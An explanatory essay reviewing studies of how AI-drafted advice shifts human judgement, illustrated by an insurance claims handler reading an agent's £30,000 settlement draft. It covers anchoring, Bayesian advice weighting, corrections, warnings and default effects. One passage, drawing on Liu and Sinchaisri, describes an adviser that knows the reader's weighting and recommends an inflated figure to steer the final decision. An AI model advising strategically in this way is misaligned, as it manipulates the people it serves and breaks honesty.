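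In one experiment, 108 researchers, mostly PhD students, reviewed a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated chart. Half of them saw the working animation, in which the paper's method improved a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, which showed an improvement of only 0.02. After this second group submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and invited them to revise. This explanation gave the reviewers no reason to punish the paper's authors for the weak first version.

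If the reviewers anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of the group that saw the working chart from the start. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring.

| | First score, frozen chart | Revised score | Score from the group that saw the working chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

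The result is stronger for the evaluation score, which measures how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer from the working-chart group gave a higher score than one from the frozen-chart group, where 50% means no difference. This chance was 64% before the correction and 49% after it (95% confidence interval 38% to 59%). The original 64% lies outside that interval, so the correction had an effect.

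For the overall score, the chance was 59% before the correction and 50% after it, with an interval of 40% to 61%. That interval includes the original 59%, so the trial can't rule out substantial anchoring on the overall score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small, and they used only one paper.

The trial also tested a different kind of anchor, because its reviewers started from their own scores and then received a clear correction. A handler who opens a draft starts from someone else's figure and may never learn that it is wrong. The trial is good evidence that trained readers can revise an opinion when new facts give them a reason to, but not of how far a recommendation moves people in the first place.

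### The case against calling it a bias

Collins argues that following informative advice is not anchoring bias, even when the advice turns out to be wrong. He makes the case by going through two experiments, published by Rastogi and colleagues in 2022, in which online workers used an AI's prediction to help them judge whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice examples on which it was that accurate. In the main part of the first experiment, they reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%.

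Rastogi and colleagues took it as a sign of anchoring when workers followed these reversed predictions, and tested whether extra time reduced it. Workers given 25 seconds disagreed with the wrong predictions more often than workers given 10, though Collins thinks the effect was barely significant. In the second experiment, people who worked alone were more accurate than people with AI help on the cases the AI got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring bias harms decisions.

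Collins points out that the workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the AI on exactly the cases where it was wrong, and they had no way to know which those were. They had good reason to trust it, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and the practice examples had confirmed this. People with AI help also did much better than people alone when the AI was right. Methods that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

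He thinks people follow advice too little more often than too much. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks.

This objection also applies to the pathology experiment. Rosbach and colleagues see the weight of 0.30 that the experts gave to poor advice as a sign that they could not fully disregard it. But nobody told the experts which of the AI's estimates were poor. A sensible reader who can't tell good advice from bad will give some weight to both, and will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

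Collins's argument shows only that a reader can have a good reason to move towards advice, not that they move by the right amount. A handler might be right to go from £20,000 to £23,000 because the agent is often accurate, but then go on to £26,000 because the number is stuck in their head. Telling these two shifts apart requires a standard for how far the handler should move.

### How far a Bayesian reader would move

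Bayes' rule says how much a person should change a belief when they receive new information. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use a simple version for numerical advice. The reader has a first estimate m with some uncertainty, measured by its variance σ₀². The advice a also contains error, with variance σₐ². Assuming that the errors follow bell curves and are independent of each other, the reader's best final estimate is

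final = (m + r·a) / (1 + r), where r = σ₀² / σₐ²

The correct weight of advice is therefore r / (1 + r), which depends only on how reliable the advice is compared with the reader's own estimate.

Suppose the handler's unaided figures are typically off by about £5,000. If the agent's figures are equally far off, then r = 1, the weight is 0.5 and the handler should settle on £25,000. If the agent is typically off by only £2,500, then r = 4, the weight is 0.8 and the handler should settle on £28,000. If the agent is typically off by £10,000, then r = 0.25, the weight is 0.2 and the handler should settle on £22,000. The number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel had nothing to do with the UN, so its correct weight was 0 and any movement towards it was a mistake.

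A weight of 0.5 in an experiment would therefore be too low for an excellent adviser and too high for a poor one.

The independence assumption is weak in the insurance example because the agent and the handler read the same papers. If a medical report exaggerates the injury, both may set the figure too high. Their agreement should therefore reassure the handler less than the formula suggests.

The formula also assumes that the advice is an honest estimate. Liu and Sinchaisri show that an adviser who knows the reader's weights could instead choose a recommendation that leads the reader to the figure the adviser wants. If the handler follows the sensible rule of moving halfway from £20,000 towards the recommended figure, an adviser who wants a final figure of £30,000 can get it by recommending £40,000.

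### Where people depart from the standard

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, collected enough data to compare people's judgements with Bayes' rule in some detail. They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked each time how likely the person pictured was to be over 21. Participants then received an AI assistant's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. Only half of them learned how accurate the AI was.

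The AI announced "Over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under. An "Over 21" announcement should therefore multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 82.5/30 = 2.75, and an "Under 21" announcement should divide them by 4. The table compares what this rule implies with what participants did on average in three situations.

| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's announcement | Belief afterwards by Bayes' rule | Average belief afterwards |
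|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (average of those at 10% or below) | Over 21 | About 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 69% | About 53% |
| 98% (average of those at 90% or above) | Under 21 | About 91% | 78% |

Participants who were unsure adjusted their answers much less than the rule implies, and those who were nearly certain adjusted them much more. Participants hardly adjusted their answers when the AI agreed with a belief they already held fairly strongly. Overall, they left their answer unchanged in 78.6% of cases. Knowing the AI's accuracy made little difference.

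A single average weight would hide this pattern. If the same pattern holds in the office, a draft might have little effect on a handler who is torn between two figures, but a large effect on one who was sure and finds that the draft disagrees. This is only a guess, because judging faces is a very different task from choosing a settlement figure.

Applying Bayes' rule is also less clear-cut than the table makes it look. The calculation assumes that the AI's errors are unrelated to what the participant noticed in the photograph. Kovach and colleagues stress that when people don't know how a source produces its recommendations, Bayes' rule gives no single answer without further assumptions. The large moves may even have been sensible. Participants' first answers were on the correct side of 50% only 61.8% of the time, so many who felt nearly certain had little reason to. Disagreement from an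 AI that was right 76.3% of the time could have been a useful warning.

Participants' accuracy rose to 66.2% after they saw the AI's announcements, but most of them would have done better by copying the AI. This supports Collins's claim that people often follow advice too little.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) report the opposite problem in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI, and the researchers had picked questions it nearly always got wrong.

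In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a draft often does, and the figures were 35% and 1% when no money was at stake. Across the experiments that compared accuracy without payment, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, participants averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

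Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Several leading AI models answered most of these questions correctly when the researchers checked, so participants could reasonably expect a useful answer. Without payment, participants also lost nothing by answering wrongly and had little reason to decline. Collins's objection to Rastogi and colleagues also applies here.

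The effect of money is harder to reconcile with well-judged trust in AI. In some conditions, participants earned $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one. In the fourth experiment, participants asked for advice less often under these incentives, 4.53 times out of six compared with 5.27, although someone who believes the advice is reliable should want it at least as much when money depends on accuracy. In the last experiment, where everyone in the AI group saw the advice anyway, payment raised their accuracy from 7% to 14%.

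The advice was equally bad whether or not participants were paid, so some of the unpaid participants must have been able to do better than they did. Paid participants may have thought harder, or they may have looked up the answer elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. Even with payment, participants with AI declined to answer only 7% of the time in the last experiment, compared with 39% for those without AI.

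These results point to a change that the weight of advice can't measure. A handler who would have said "I can't value this claim until the hospital replies" has no first figure to put into the formula. If the draft leads that handler to approve £30,000, it has replaced a request for more evidence with a number. This could be the most expensive effect of a bad draft, and a record of the handler's figures before and after reading would miss it. However, Marcoccia and colleagues tested only advice that was nearly always wrong, so they don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as often when advice is usually right. The insurer may also want fewer delays if the draft is good.

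### What a shift in judgement proves

A handler's move from £20,000 to £25,000 after reading a draft doesn't prove that the draft caused it. Handlers who look at the same papers twice may change their figure anyway, which is why the pathology results are hard to interpret. An insurer could test this by asking some handlers to value a claim twice without a draft, and others to read the draft between their two valuations. If the second group moves further towards £30,000 on average, the draft has changed the handlers' judgement as well as the file, and Premise 2 of the argument for harmless drafts is false for those claims.

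Such a difference wouldn't prove bias. To test for bias, the insurer would need to know how accurate the agent and its handlers usually are, then compare the weight handlers give the draft with the weight those accuracy rates justify. The difference wouldn't prove harm either, since the pathologists became more accurate on average with the AI's help. A small average shift wouldn't prove safety, because it could come from a few handlers who copy the draft and many who ignore it.

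The dispute about bias also doesn't settle whether the shift can be reversed. Suppose the handler moved to £25,000 because the agent is usually right, and the insurer then discovers that this draft counted one loss twice. The handler's move was reasonable, but £5,000 of the figure comes from the draft's error. A perfect Bayesian would drop the draft's contribution and go back to what the papers support. Real readers can do the same only to the extent that they can identify and remove the draft's influence.

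## Whether the influence ends when the draft is rejected or withdrawn

The handler may read the £30,000 recommendation and decide not to use it. The insurer may discover that the agent counted one loss twice and tell the handler to ignore the draft. Or the insurer may switch the agent off, so that the handler values the next claim alone. If a draft changes only a file, its influence should end at that point in each case.

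Researchers have studied rejection and removal directly with AI tools, but the best evidence on withdrawal is older and comes from experiments with false test scores, corrected news reports and mock juries.

### Refusing a suggestion

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 participants, on whether people take on an AI's view while they write. Participants wrote a short essay on a debated issue and then rated their own opinion on a five-point scale. Some wrote with an assistant that offered to complete their sentences, which the researchers had set up to favour one side.

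*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Some of them had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who had written alone. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted no suggestions, and their opinions shifted too.

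No other AI experiment comes as close to the case of a handler who reads a draft and rejects it. But the half-point shift is an average for everyone who had the assistant, so the shift among writers who accepted nothing could be larger or smaller. Those writers also chose for themselves not to accept anything. A writer who already liked standardised tests might ignore the suggestions because they added nothing, and would then agree with the AI at the end without having changed their mind.

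The second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks beforehand. Each participant then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking.

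In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Telling people that an AI was biased doesn't show that its arguments were false, though. One suggestion was that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who finds that argument convincing has no obvious reason to abandon it after learning that the researchers had set the AI up to oppose the death penalty.

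The arguments alone don't explain the whole effect. A third group in the first experiment read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing, and the list shifted opinions less than the assistant did. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the cause. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or had one side's arguments fresher in mind. The first two explanations require that the AI changed the essay, which it may do even when the writer types every word.

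### How a refused suggestion can still shape the work

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at how that might happen. They asked 19 people to write about social media's effect on society using a biased assistant that offered text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. They then replayed each session and asked the writer what they had been thinking. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

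Writers who disagreed with a suggestion often stayed on its topic. One, who had a low opinion of social media, said the positive suggestions created an urge to argue against them. Similarly, a handler who thinks £30,000 is absurd may spend the next half hour working out which of the draft's items are too high. Although the handler has rejected the figure, the draft still determines what they look at, and they may never check whether the policy covers the accident.

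The writers in the study felt in control because they could always edit the text. One said "I could take it back", which is essentially Premise 3, but also admitted drifting from a neutral position. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this sense of control may have hidden the influence. Writers could choose which suggestions to accept, but not which ideas the AI showed them.

They also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions in an earlier experiment. If a participant saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. In the text that participants wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. At that ratio, a topic that would otherwise come up in 20% of essays would come up in about 29%.

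Bhat and colleagues say that their work is "not strictly causal". The assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed, so someone who had started on loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Some of the self-written text also came from people who had accepted other suggestions on the same topic and were building on them. The logs are therefore consistent with refused suggestions steering people, but they don't isolate that effect. An assistant that interrupts at every pause may also have more influence than a draft that a handler reads once.

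### Taking the AI away

A handler who has worked with the agent for months may carry its habits into claims that the agent did not work on. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using a simple medical game in which participants classified tissue images as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells, and the right answer depended only on which colour was more common.

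In the main version, a fictitious AI labelled 60 images and got 50 right. The ten it got wrong were all of one type, with a 60/40 split between the colours. Participants then sorted 25 more images without the AI, including five of the type it always got wrong.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task in three experiments to see whether warnings would help. In the first, they told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. In the other two, some participants read a general message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image that the AI always got wrong.

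| Experiment | Group | Errors in the first phase | Errors in the second phase, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI in the first phase | 35% | 18% |
| | Never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third | AI in the first phase | 37% | 33% |
| 2026, first | AI, no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2026, second | AI, no warning | About 30% | About 28% |
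| | AI, general warning | About 17% | About 14% |
| 2026, third | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| | Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

People who worked without the AI found these images easy. In the second experiment of 2023, removing the AI roughly halved participants' errors, but their error rate was still more than three times that of the group that had worked alone throughout. In the third experiment, which had 40 images in each phase, errors did not fall significantly.

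The influence also spread to images that the AI had never labelled. The second phase included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. In the second experiment of 2023, participants who had used the AI put 58% of these images in the category that its mistakes had favoured, compared with 43% for participants who had not. Many people noticed that the AI made mistakes (58% of its users in that experiment and about 81% of all participants in the next), but the group as a whole was still influenced.

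Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to go back to looking carefully once the labels disappear, or that they may have learned a new rule from the labels. The lack of a clear drop in the third experiment fits the second explanation better. The difference matters to an insurer because a lapse of attention should pass by itself, while a handler who has learned a wrong rule may keep applying it until somebody corrects it.

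The warnings in the 2026 experiments seem to have reduced the carry-over, though the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. In the first experiment, the groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. In the second, warned participants made fewer errors over the whole session. In the third, unwarned participants still made significantly more errors than the unassisted group after the AI was turned off, and warned participants did not. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that the warning worked. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, and the warned group's 15% error rate is more than twice the unassisted group's 6%. Warnings also made no significant difference to how people sorted the evenly split images.

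The two online experiments of 2026 took 13 or 14 minutes on average, so the results show what people do within minutes of losing the AI. The participants were students and online workers, and their answers did not affect anyone's health.

### Learning from a good adviser

The AI in those experiments always made the same mistake, so anything people learned from that mistake was bound to hurt them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) also tested an accurate AI.

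In their first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder. Working alone, participants answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then worked with an AI that gave that answer about 65% of the time. On each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs.

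When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time. Yet the answers they gave before seeing the AI's response shifted toward the AI's. They chose "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. Although they were free to reject all of the AI's advice, they still picked up its tendency and applied it to new cases.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. After practice with an algorithm that was always correct, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm whose answers were about 25 points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, but Glickman and Sharot measured about the same influence from both.

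So carry-over can be ordinary learning, and an insurer whose agent is good might welcome it. Glickman and Sharot add that copying an AI's bias can be rational for someone who believes the AI is better at the task. They don't know how long either effect lasts.

*When the Model Trains You* (Kwong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital case that suggests something similar can happen to professionals. Researchers at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts from ultrasound images whether a child's swollen kidney has an obstruction. They recorded the model's predictions but didn't use them in care. During the trial, a clinician named Rickard began to anticipate the model's predictions. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the share of children with the condition whom Rickard sent for invasive scans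 fell from 80% to 58% over three years, and presents the change as good for patients.

*The silent trial*, which describes how the hospital tested the model, explains that the researchers hid its predictions from the clinical team to avoid influencing decisions. Rickard's habits may therefore have changed for another reason. SickKids distinguishes between clinicians whose beliefs shift because they have seen a model's outputs and those whose beliefs shift because they have collected and labelled its data, and puts Rickard in the second group. The case also involves one person, with no comparison group, over a period in which most clinicians would learn something anyway. It is a reason to look for the effect in real workplaces, but it provides little evidence of the effect's size.

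### Learning that the draft was wrong

When the insurer tells the handler that the agent counted a loss twice, it removes the reason for believing the figure, which goes further than saying that the agent may be biased. Psychologists have studied this situation since the 1970s, mostly without AI.

In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. They told some participants that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. Then the researchers revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance. Participants given high scores still thought they were better at the task than those given low ones.

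In a second experiment, the debriefing also explained how a first impression can survive after its basis is gone. This generally removed the participants' false beliefs about themselves. Few other results in this area show that something people heard afterwards undid most of the damage.

One reason corrections fall short is that they can leave a gap in the reader's explanation of events. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, but they did so less when the correction also pointed to another cause, such as arson.

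Telling a reader to ignore the £30,000 leaves the same kind of gap, and giving the correct total of £20,000 fills it. This may be why the peer reviewers in Liu and colleagues' trial corrected their scores so well after getting a working chart to replace the faulty one.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give very different estimates of how much influence remains after a correction. *Debunking* (Chan et al., 2017) compared people who had read false information and then a correction with people who had read neither, and found a large difference of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of only −0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

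These estimates differ enough to change the answer for the insurer. Suppose different handlers' unaided figures for the same claim have a standard deviation of £5,000. A tenth of that is £500, which most insurers could tolerate, while three-quarters is £3,750. Neither estimate comes from claims work, so the calculation shows only how much it matters which is closer.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when time had passed before the correction. An insurer that trusts its agent, copies the agent's figure into several documents and finds the mistake a month later would meet all three conditions.

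A correction that worked at first may also weaken over time. In research on the "sleeper effect", people read a persuasive message and then learn that its source is unreliable. They discount the message at first, but some later move towards its position, apparently because they remember the content better than the reason to doubt it. In their meta-analysis *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) found this effect only under certain conditions, such as when the message was convincing to begin with. The same could happen to a handler who puts a corrected claim aside for six months. No experiment described here followed readers of AI drafts for nearly that long.

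### Jurors who are told to disregard evidence

Courts rely on a similar withdrawal when a witness mentions something inadmissible and the judge tells the jury to disregard it. Steblay and colleagues (2006) reviewed 48 studies of this practice in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. They found that the evidence still influenced verdicts after the instruction, although jurors may comply better when the judge explains the ruling.

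An experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible Testimony, Instructions to Disregard, and the Jury*, suggests that jurors can disregard evidence, but that whether they do depends on why it was excluded. Mock jurors learned of a secretly recorded confession, which the judge then excluded. Those told that the recording was barely audible convicted about as often as jurors who had never heard of the confession, while those told that the police had obtained the recording illegally convicted more often.

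The jurors seem to have disregarded the recording when they had reason to think it was unreliable, but not when they thought it was accurate and were barred from using it only because it was illegal. This is fairly good news for the insurer, which would normally withdraw a draft because it was mistaken. It also suggests that the notice to the handler should give the reason for the withdrawal.

### Why warnings helped in one task and not in the other

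Warnings reduced errors in at least some of the tissue experiments but did not help the essay writers. This could be because someone who distrusts a label on a tissue image can check the image to see which colour there is more of, but has no similar way to check an argument about the death penalty. If so, a warning should help a handler who is adding up invoices more than one who is deciding how much to award for pain and suffering.

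The benefit is not dependable within the tissue task either. The same general message was associated with far fewer errors during the assisted phase in the second experiment of 2026 (about 17%, compared with 30%), but only slightly fewer in the third (32%, compared with 35%). Warnings can also backfire. Vicente and Matute mention research by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

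The timing of a warning matters more for whether a draft is reversible. Vicente and Matute always gave their warnings before people saw any advice, so a warning that worked may have prevented some of the influence rather than removed it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a debriefing after the essay, and it failed. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning next to each biased suggestion would work, but that would also be prevention.

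### What a reader may rightly keep

Influence that remains after a draft is rejected or withdrawn is not always a fault. Suppose the £30,000 consisted of £20,000 in losses the handler would have found alone, a £3,000 physiotherapy invoice the handler would have missed, and £7,000 the agent counted twice. After the correction, the handler settles on £23,000. The draft has permanently raised the handler's figure by £3,000, which the claimant is owed.

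Suppose instead that there was no such invoice and the agent counted £10,000 twice. A handler who settles on £23,000 after the correction has kept £3,000 of the agent's mistake. The handler starts and ends with the same two figures in both cases, so we can't tell from them which has happened.

Most of the experiments have this ambiguity to some degree. The essay writers may have kept good arguments they hadn't thought of before. The evenly split tissue images had no right answer, so following the AI's earlier pattern is hard to call a mistake. The 60/40 images are clearer because participants had learned the correct rule and could apply it, so those who repeated the AI's errors were wrong by that rule.

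The false scores in Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's experiment are the clearest case. Once participants knew that the researchers had fixed the scores in advance, they had no reason to keep treating them as evidence of ability.

An insurer could create the same conditions with a draft that carries no information about the claim, such as one the agent wrote for a different claimant and saved in the wrong folder. The handler reads the draft and values the claim, then learns about the mix-up and values it again. The handler has to believe the explanation, because someone who suspects the figure was relevant has a reason to keep using it. If handlers who believe it still settle on higher figures, on average, than colleagues who never saw the draft, the difference is unjustified influence from the draft.

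## Why the drafted option tends to become the final one

A draft can determine the settlement without changing the handler's opinion of the claim. Suppose the handler reads the £30,000 recommendation and still thinks the claim is worth £20,000. The settlement form already contains the agent's figure. Approving it takes one click, while changing it means entering a new one, giving a reason and perhaps defending it to a manager. It is late on a Friday, so the handler approves the £30,000.

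This is the default effect, in which the agent's figure stands because nobody changed it. Anchoring, by contrast, changes the handler's estimate. An anchored handler comes to believe in £25,000 and would write that figure on a blank form, whereas the handler who clicked would still write £20,000. The insurer would get a weight of advice of 0 if it used this handler's opinion and 1 if it used the payment.

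The handler was free to reject the draft, as Premise 3 requires, and knew it. How much that freedom protects the insurer depends on how often handlers reject drafts when doing so has a downside for them.

### Organ donors

The best-known evidence comes from organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be donors. Some participants were non-donors unless they opted in, some were donors unless they opted out, and some had to choose with no default. Consent was 42% in the opt-in group, 82% in the opt-out group and 79% in the group with no default. *In the Literature* (2005) points out that the sample was small.

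Johnson and Goldstein also compared rates of consent to organ donation in European countries. The rates ran from about 4% to 28% in the four opt-in countries and from about 86% to almost 100% in the seven opt-out countries. But an opt-out country counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it. An insurer that counted every unchanged draft as a handler's agreement would likewise be assuming that anyone who doesn't object agrees. Consent is also only one step towards a transplant. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, concludes that presumed consent is one of many factors that affect how many organs people donate.

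Compared with the group that had no default, the opt-out default raised consent by only three points, while the opt-in default lowered it by 37. A default changes little when it matches what most people already want. By analogy, a good draft would rarely change a handler's decision through the default effect, and most of the effect would come from drafts the handler would not have written.

### Average effects and publication bias

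*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations. In choices between two options, the increase was about 27 percentage points.

That average covers 58 effects, of which 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning the default lowered uptake. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer decisions and weaker effects on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues also left out comparisons with a forced choice, so the 27 points are the gap between two opposite defaults. An insurer deciding whether to fill in the settlement figure needs to know the gap between a default and a blank field, which was three points or 37 in Johnson and Goldstein's experiment,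 depending on the default.

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. A broader meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues in 2022 put the average effect of 447 nudges at 0.43 standard deviations. Critics replied that the published average is too high because journals favour studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and estimated an average of 0.04. Szászi and colleagues estimated −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). The debate continues, and in May 2026 *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, by Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, reported a similar result for climate measures.

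Those corrections apply to nudges in general, including reminders and redesigned labels. The website The Behavioral Scientist reports that nudges which change the structure of a decision, including defaults, still had an average effect of 0.12 after the correction, while almost all the others fell to 0.02 or less. According to PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, Maier and colleagues allow that some nudges may work even where the average effect is near zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objects to averaging such different interventions.

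In their own checks for publication bias, Jachimowicz and colleagues found signs that, if anything, default studies with larger effects were missing. They warn, though, that one of the checks is unreliable when results vary this much. The dispute is therefore a good reason to distrust 0.68 as a forecast, but it doesn't show that defaults are weak. Even a perfectly corrected average would be a poor guide to one claims office, because individual results range from large effects to reversed ones.

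### Why a default wins

Jachimowicz and colleagues test three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is ease, because keeping the default takes less work than changing it. The second is endorsement, where people take the default as a sign of what its designer recommends. The third is endowment, where people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss. Studies whose defaults suggested endorsement or endowment tended to find larger effects.

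All three could apply to the £30,000. The handler may want to avoid the typing, or may assume that the insurer wouldn't install an agent whose figures it distrusted. Or the draft may become the handler's reference point. With £30,000 on the screen, a £20,000 offer looks like taking £10,000 away from the claimant, which it wouldn't if the form were blank.

Endorsement overlaps with ordinary advice, since a handler who infers from the draft that £30,000 is probably right has changed their belief, perhaps with good reason. Ease and endowment can make a handler more likely to keep the drafted figure even when their belief hasn't changed.

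### A cost for being wrong on one's own

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the reference-point idea mathematically. A person chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as rejecting or accepting an applicant. The loss is c_I for rejecting a good applicant and c_II for accepting a bad one.

The organisation cares only about those two costs. The person also feels an extra cost for an error that goes against the system's recommendation, but not for a correct decision that goes against it. The extra cost is Δ_II for accepting a bad applicant whom the system would have rejected, and Δ_I for rejecting a good applicant whom the system would have accepted.

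When the system recommends rejection, the person accepts only if

P(bad) ≤ c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ_II)

Suppose both ordinary errors cost 1 and the extra cost is d. Let p be the chance that the applicant is good, given everything the person knows. Rejecting costs p on average, because it is a mistake only if the applicant is good. Accepting costs (1 − p)(1 + d). The person therefore accepts when p ≥ (1 − p)(1 + d), which rearranges to

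p ≥ (1 + d) / (2 + d)

With no extra loss, d = 0 and the threshold is 1/2. The threshold rises to 2/3 at d = 1 and 4/5 at d = 3. At d = 1, a person who thinks an applicant has a 60% chance of being good will reject them if the system recommends rejection.

If the system recommends acceptance and the same extra penalty applies, the threshold for accepting an applicant drops to 1/(2 + d), which is 1/3 when d = 1. Every applicant whose chance of being good is between 1/3 and 2/3 then gets whatever the system recommended.

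The probability p already reflects any information in the recommendation. Collins's defence of following good advice applies to a reader who changes p because the system is usually right, but not to the higher threshold, which doesn't depend on how good the system is. The reader may still be acting sensibly from their own point of view. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits and backlash as possible sources of the extra penalty (a recorded override can attract blame), along with the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

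A person who follows a recommendation too readily wastes information that they have and the system lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make a recommendation worse than none, though it doesn't in their main example. In that example, the person and the system each get a different number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and an applicant is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. When both kinds of error carry a loss of 1, a person working alone is wrong 25% of the time. A recommendation with no extra loss attached halves that to 12.5%. If the person feels an extra loss of 1 for wrongly overriding a rejection, the error rate rises only to about 13.2%. A person who always follows the system is wrong 25% of the time, the same as with no recommendation.

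So in this example a moderate reluctance to override does little damage, and the recommendation is still well worth having. The model can't show how large d is in a real office, or whether it is above zero, so we need evidence about what people do with drafts.

### Doctors who rewrite their drafts

Many hospitals now use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and their doctors reject or rewrite most of the drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks. The clinicians saw each patient's message next to a draft and could start from the draft or a blank page. The system did not let them send a draft without reviewing it first.

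They started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages (58%). They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in 227 of those replies (43%), or about a quarter of all messages.

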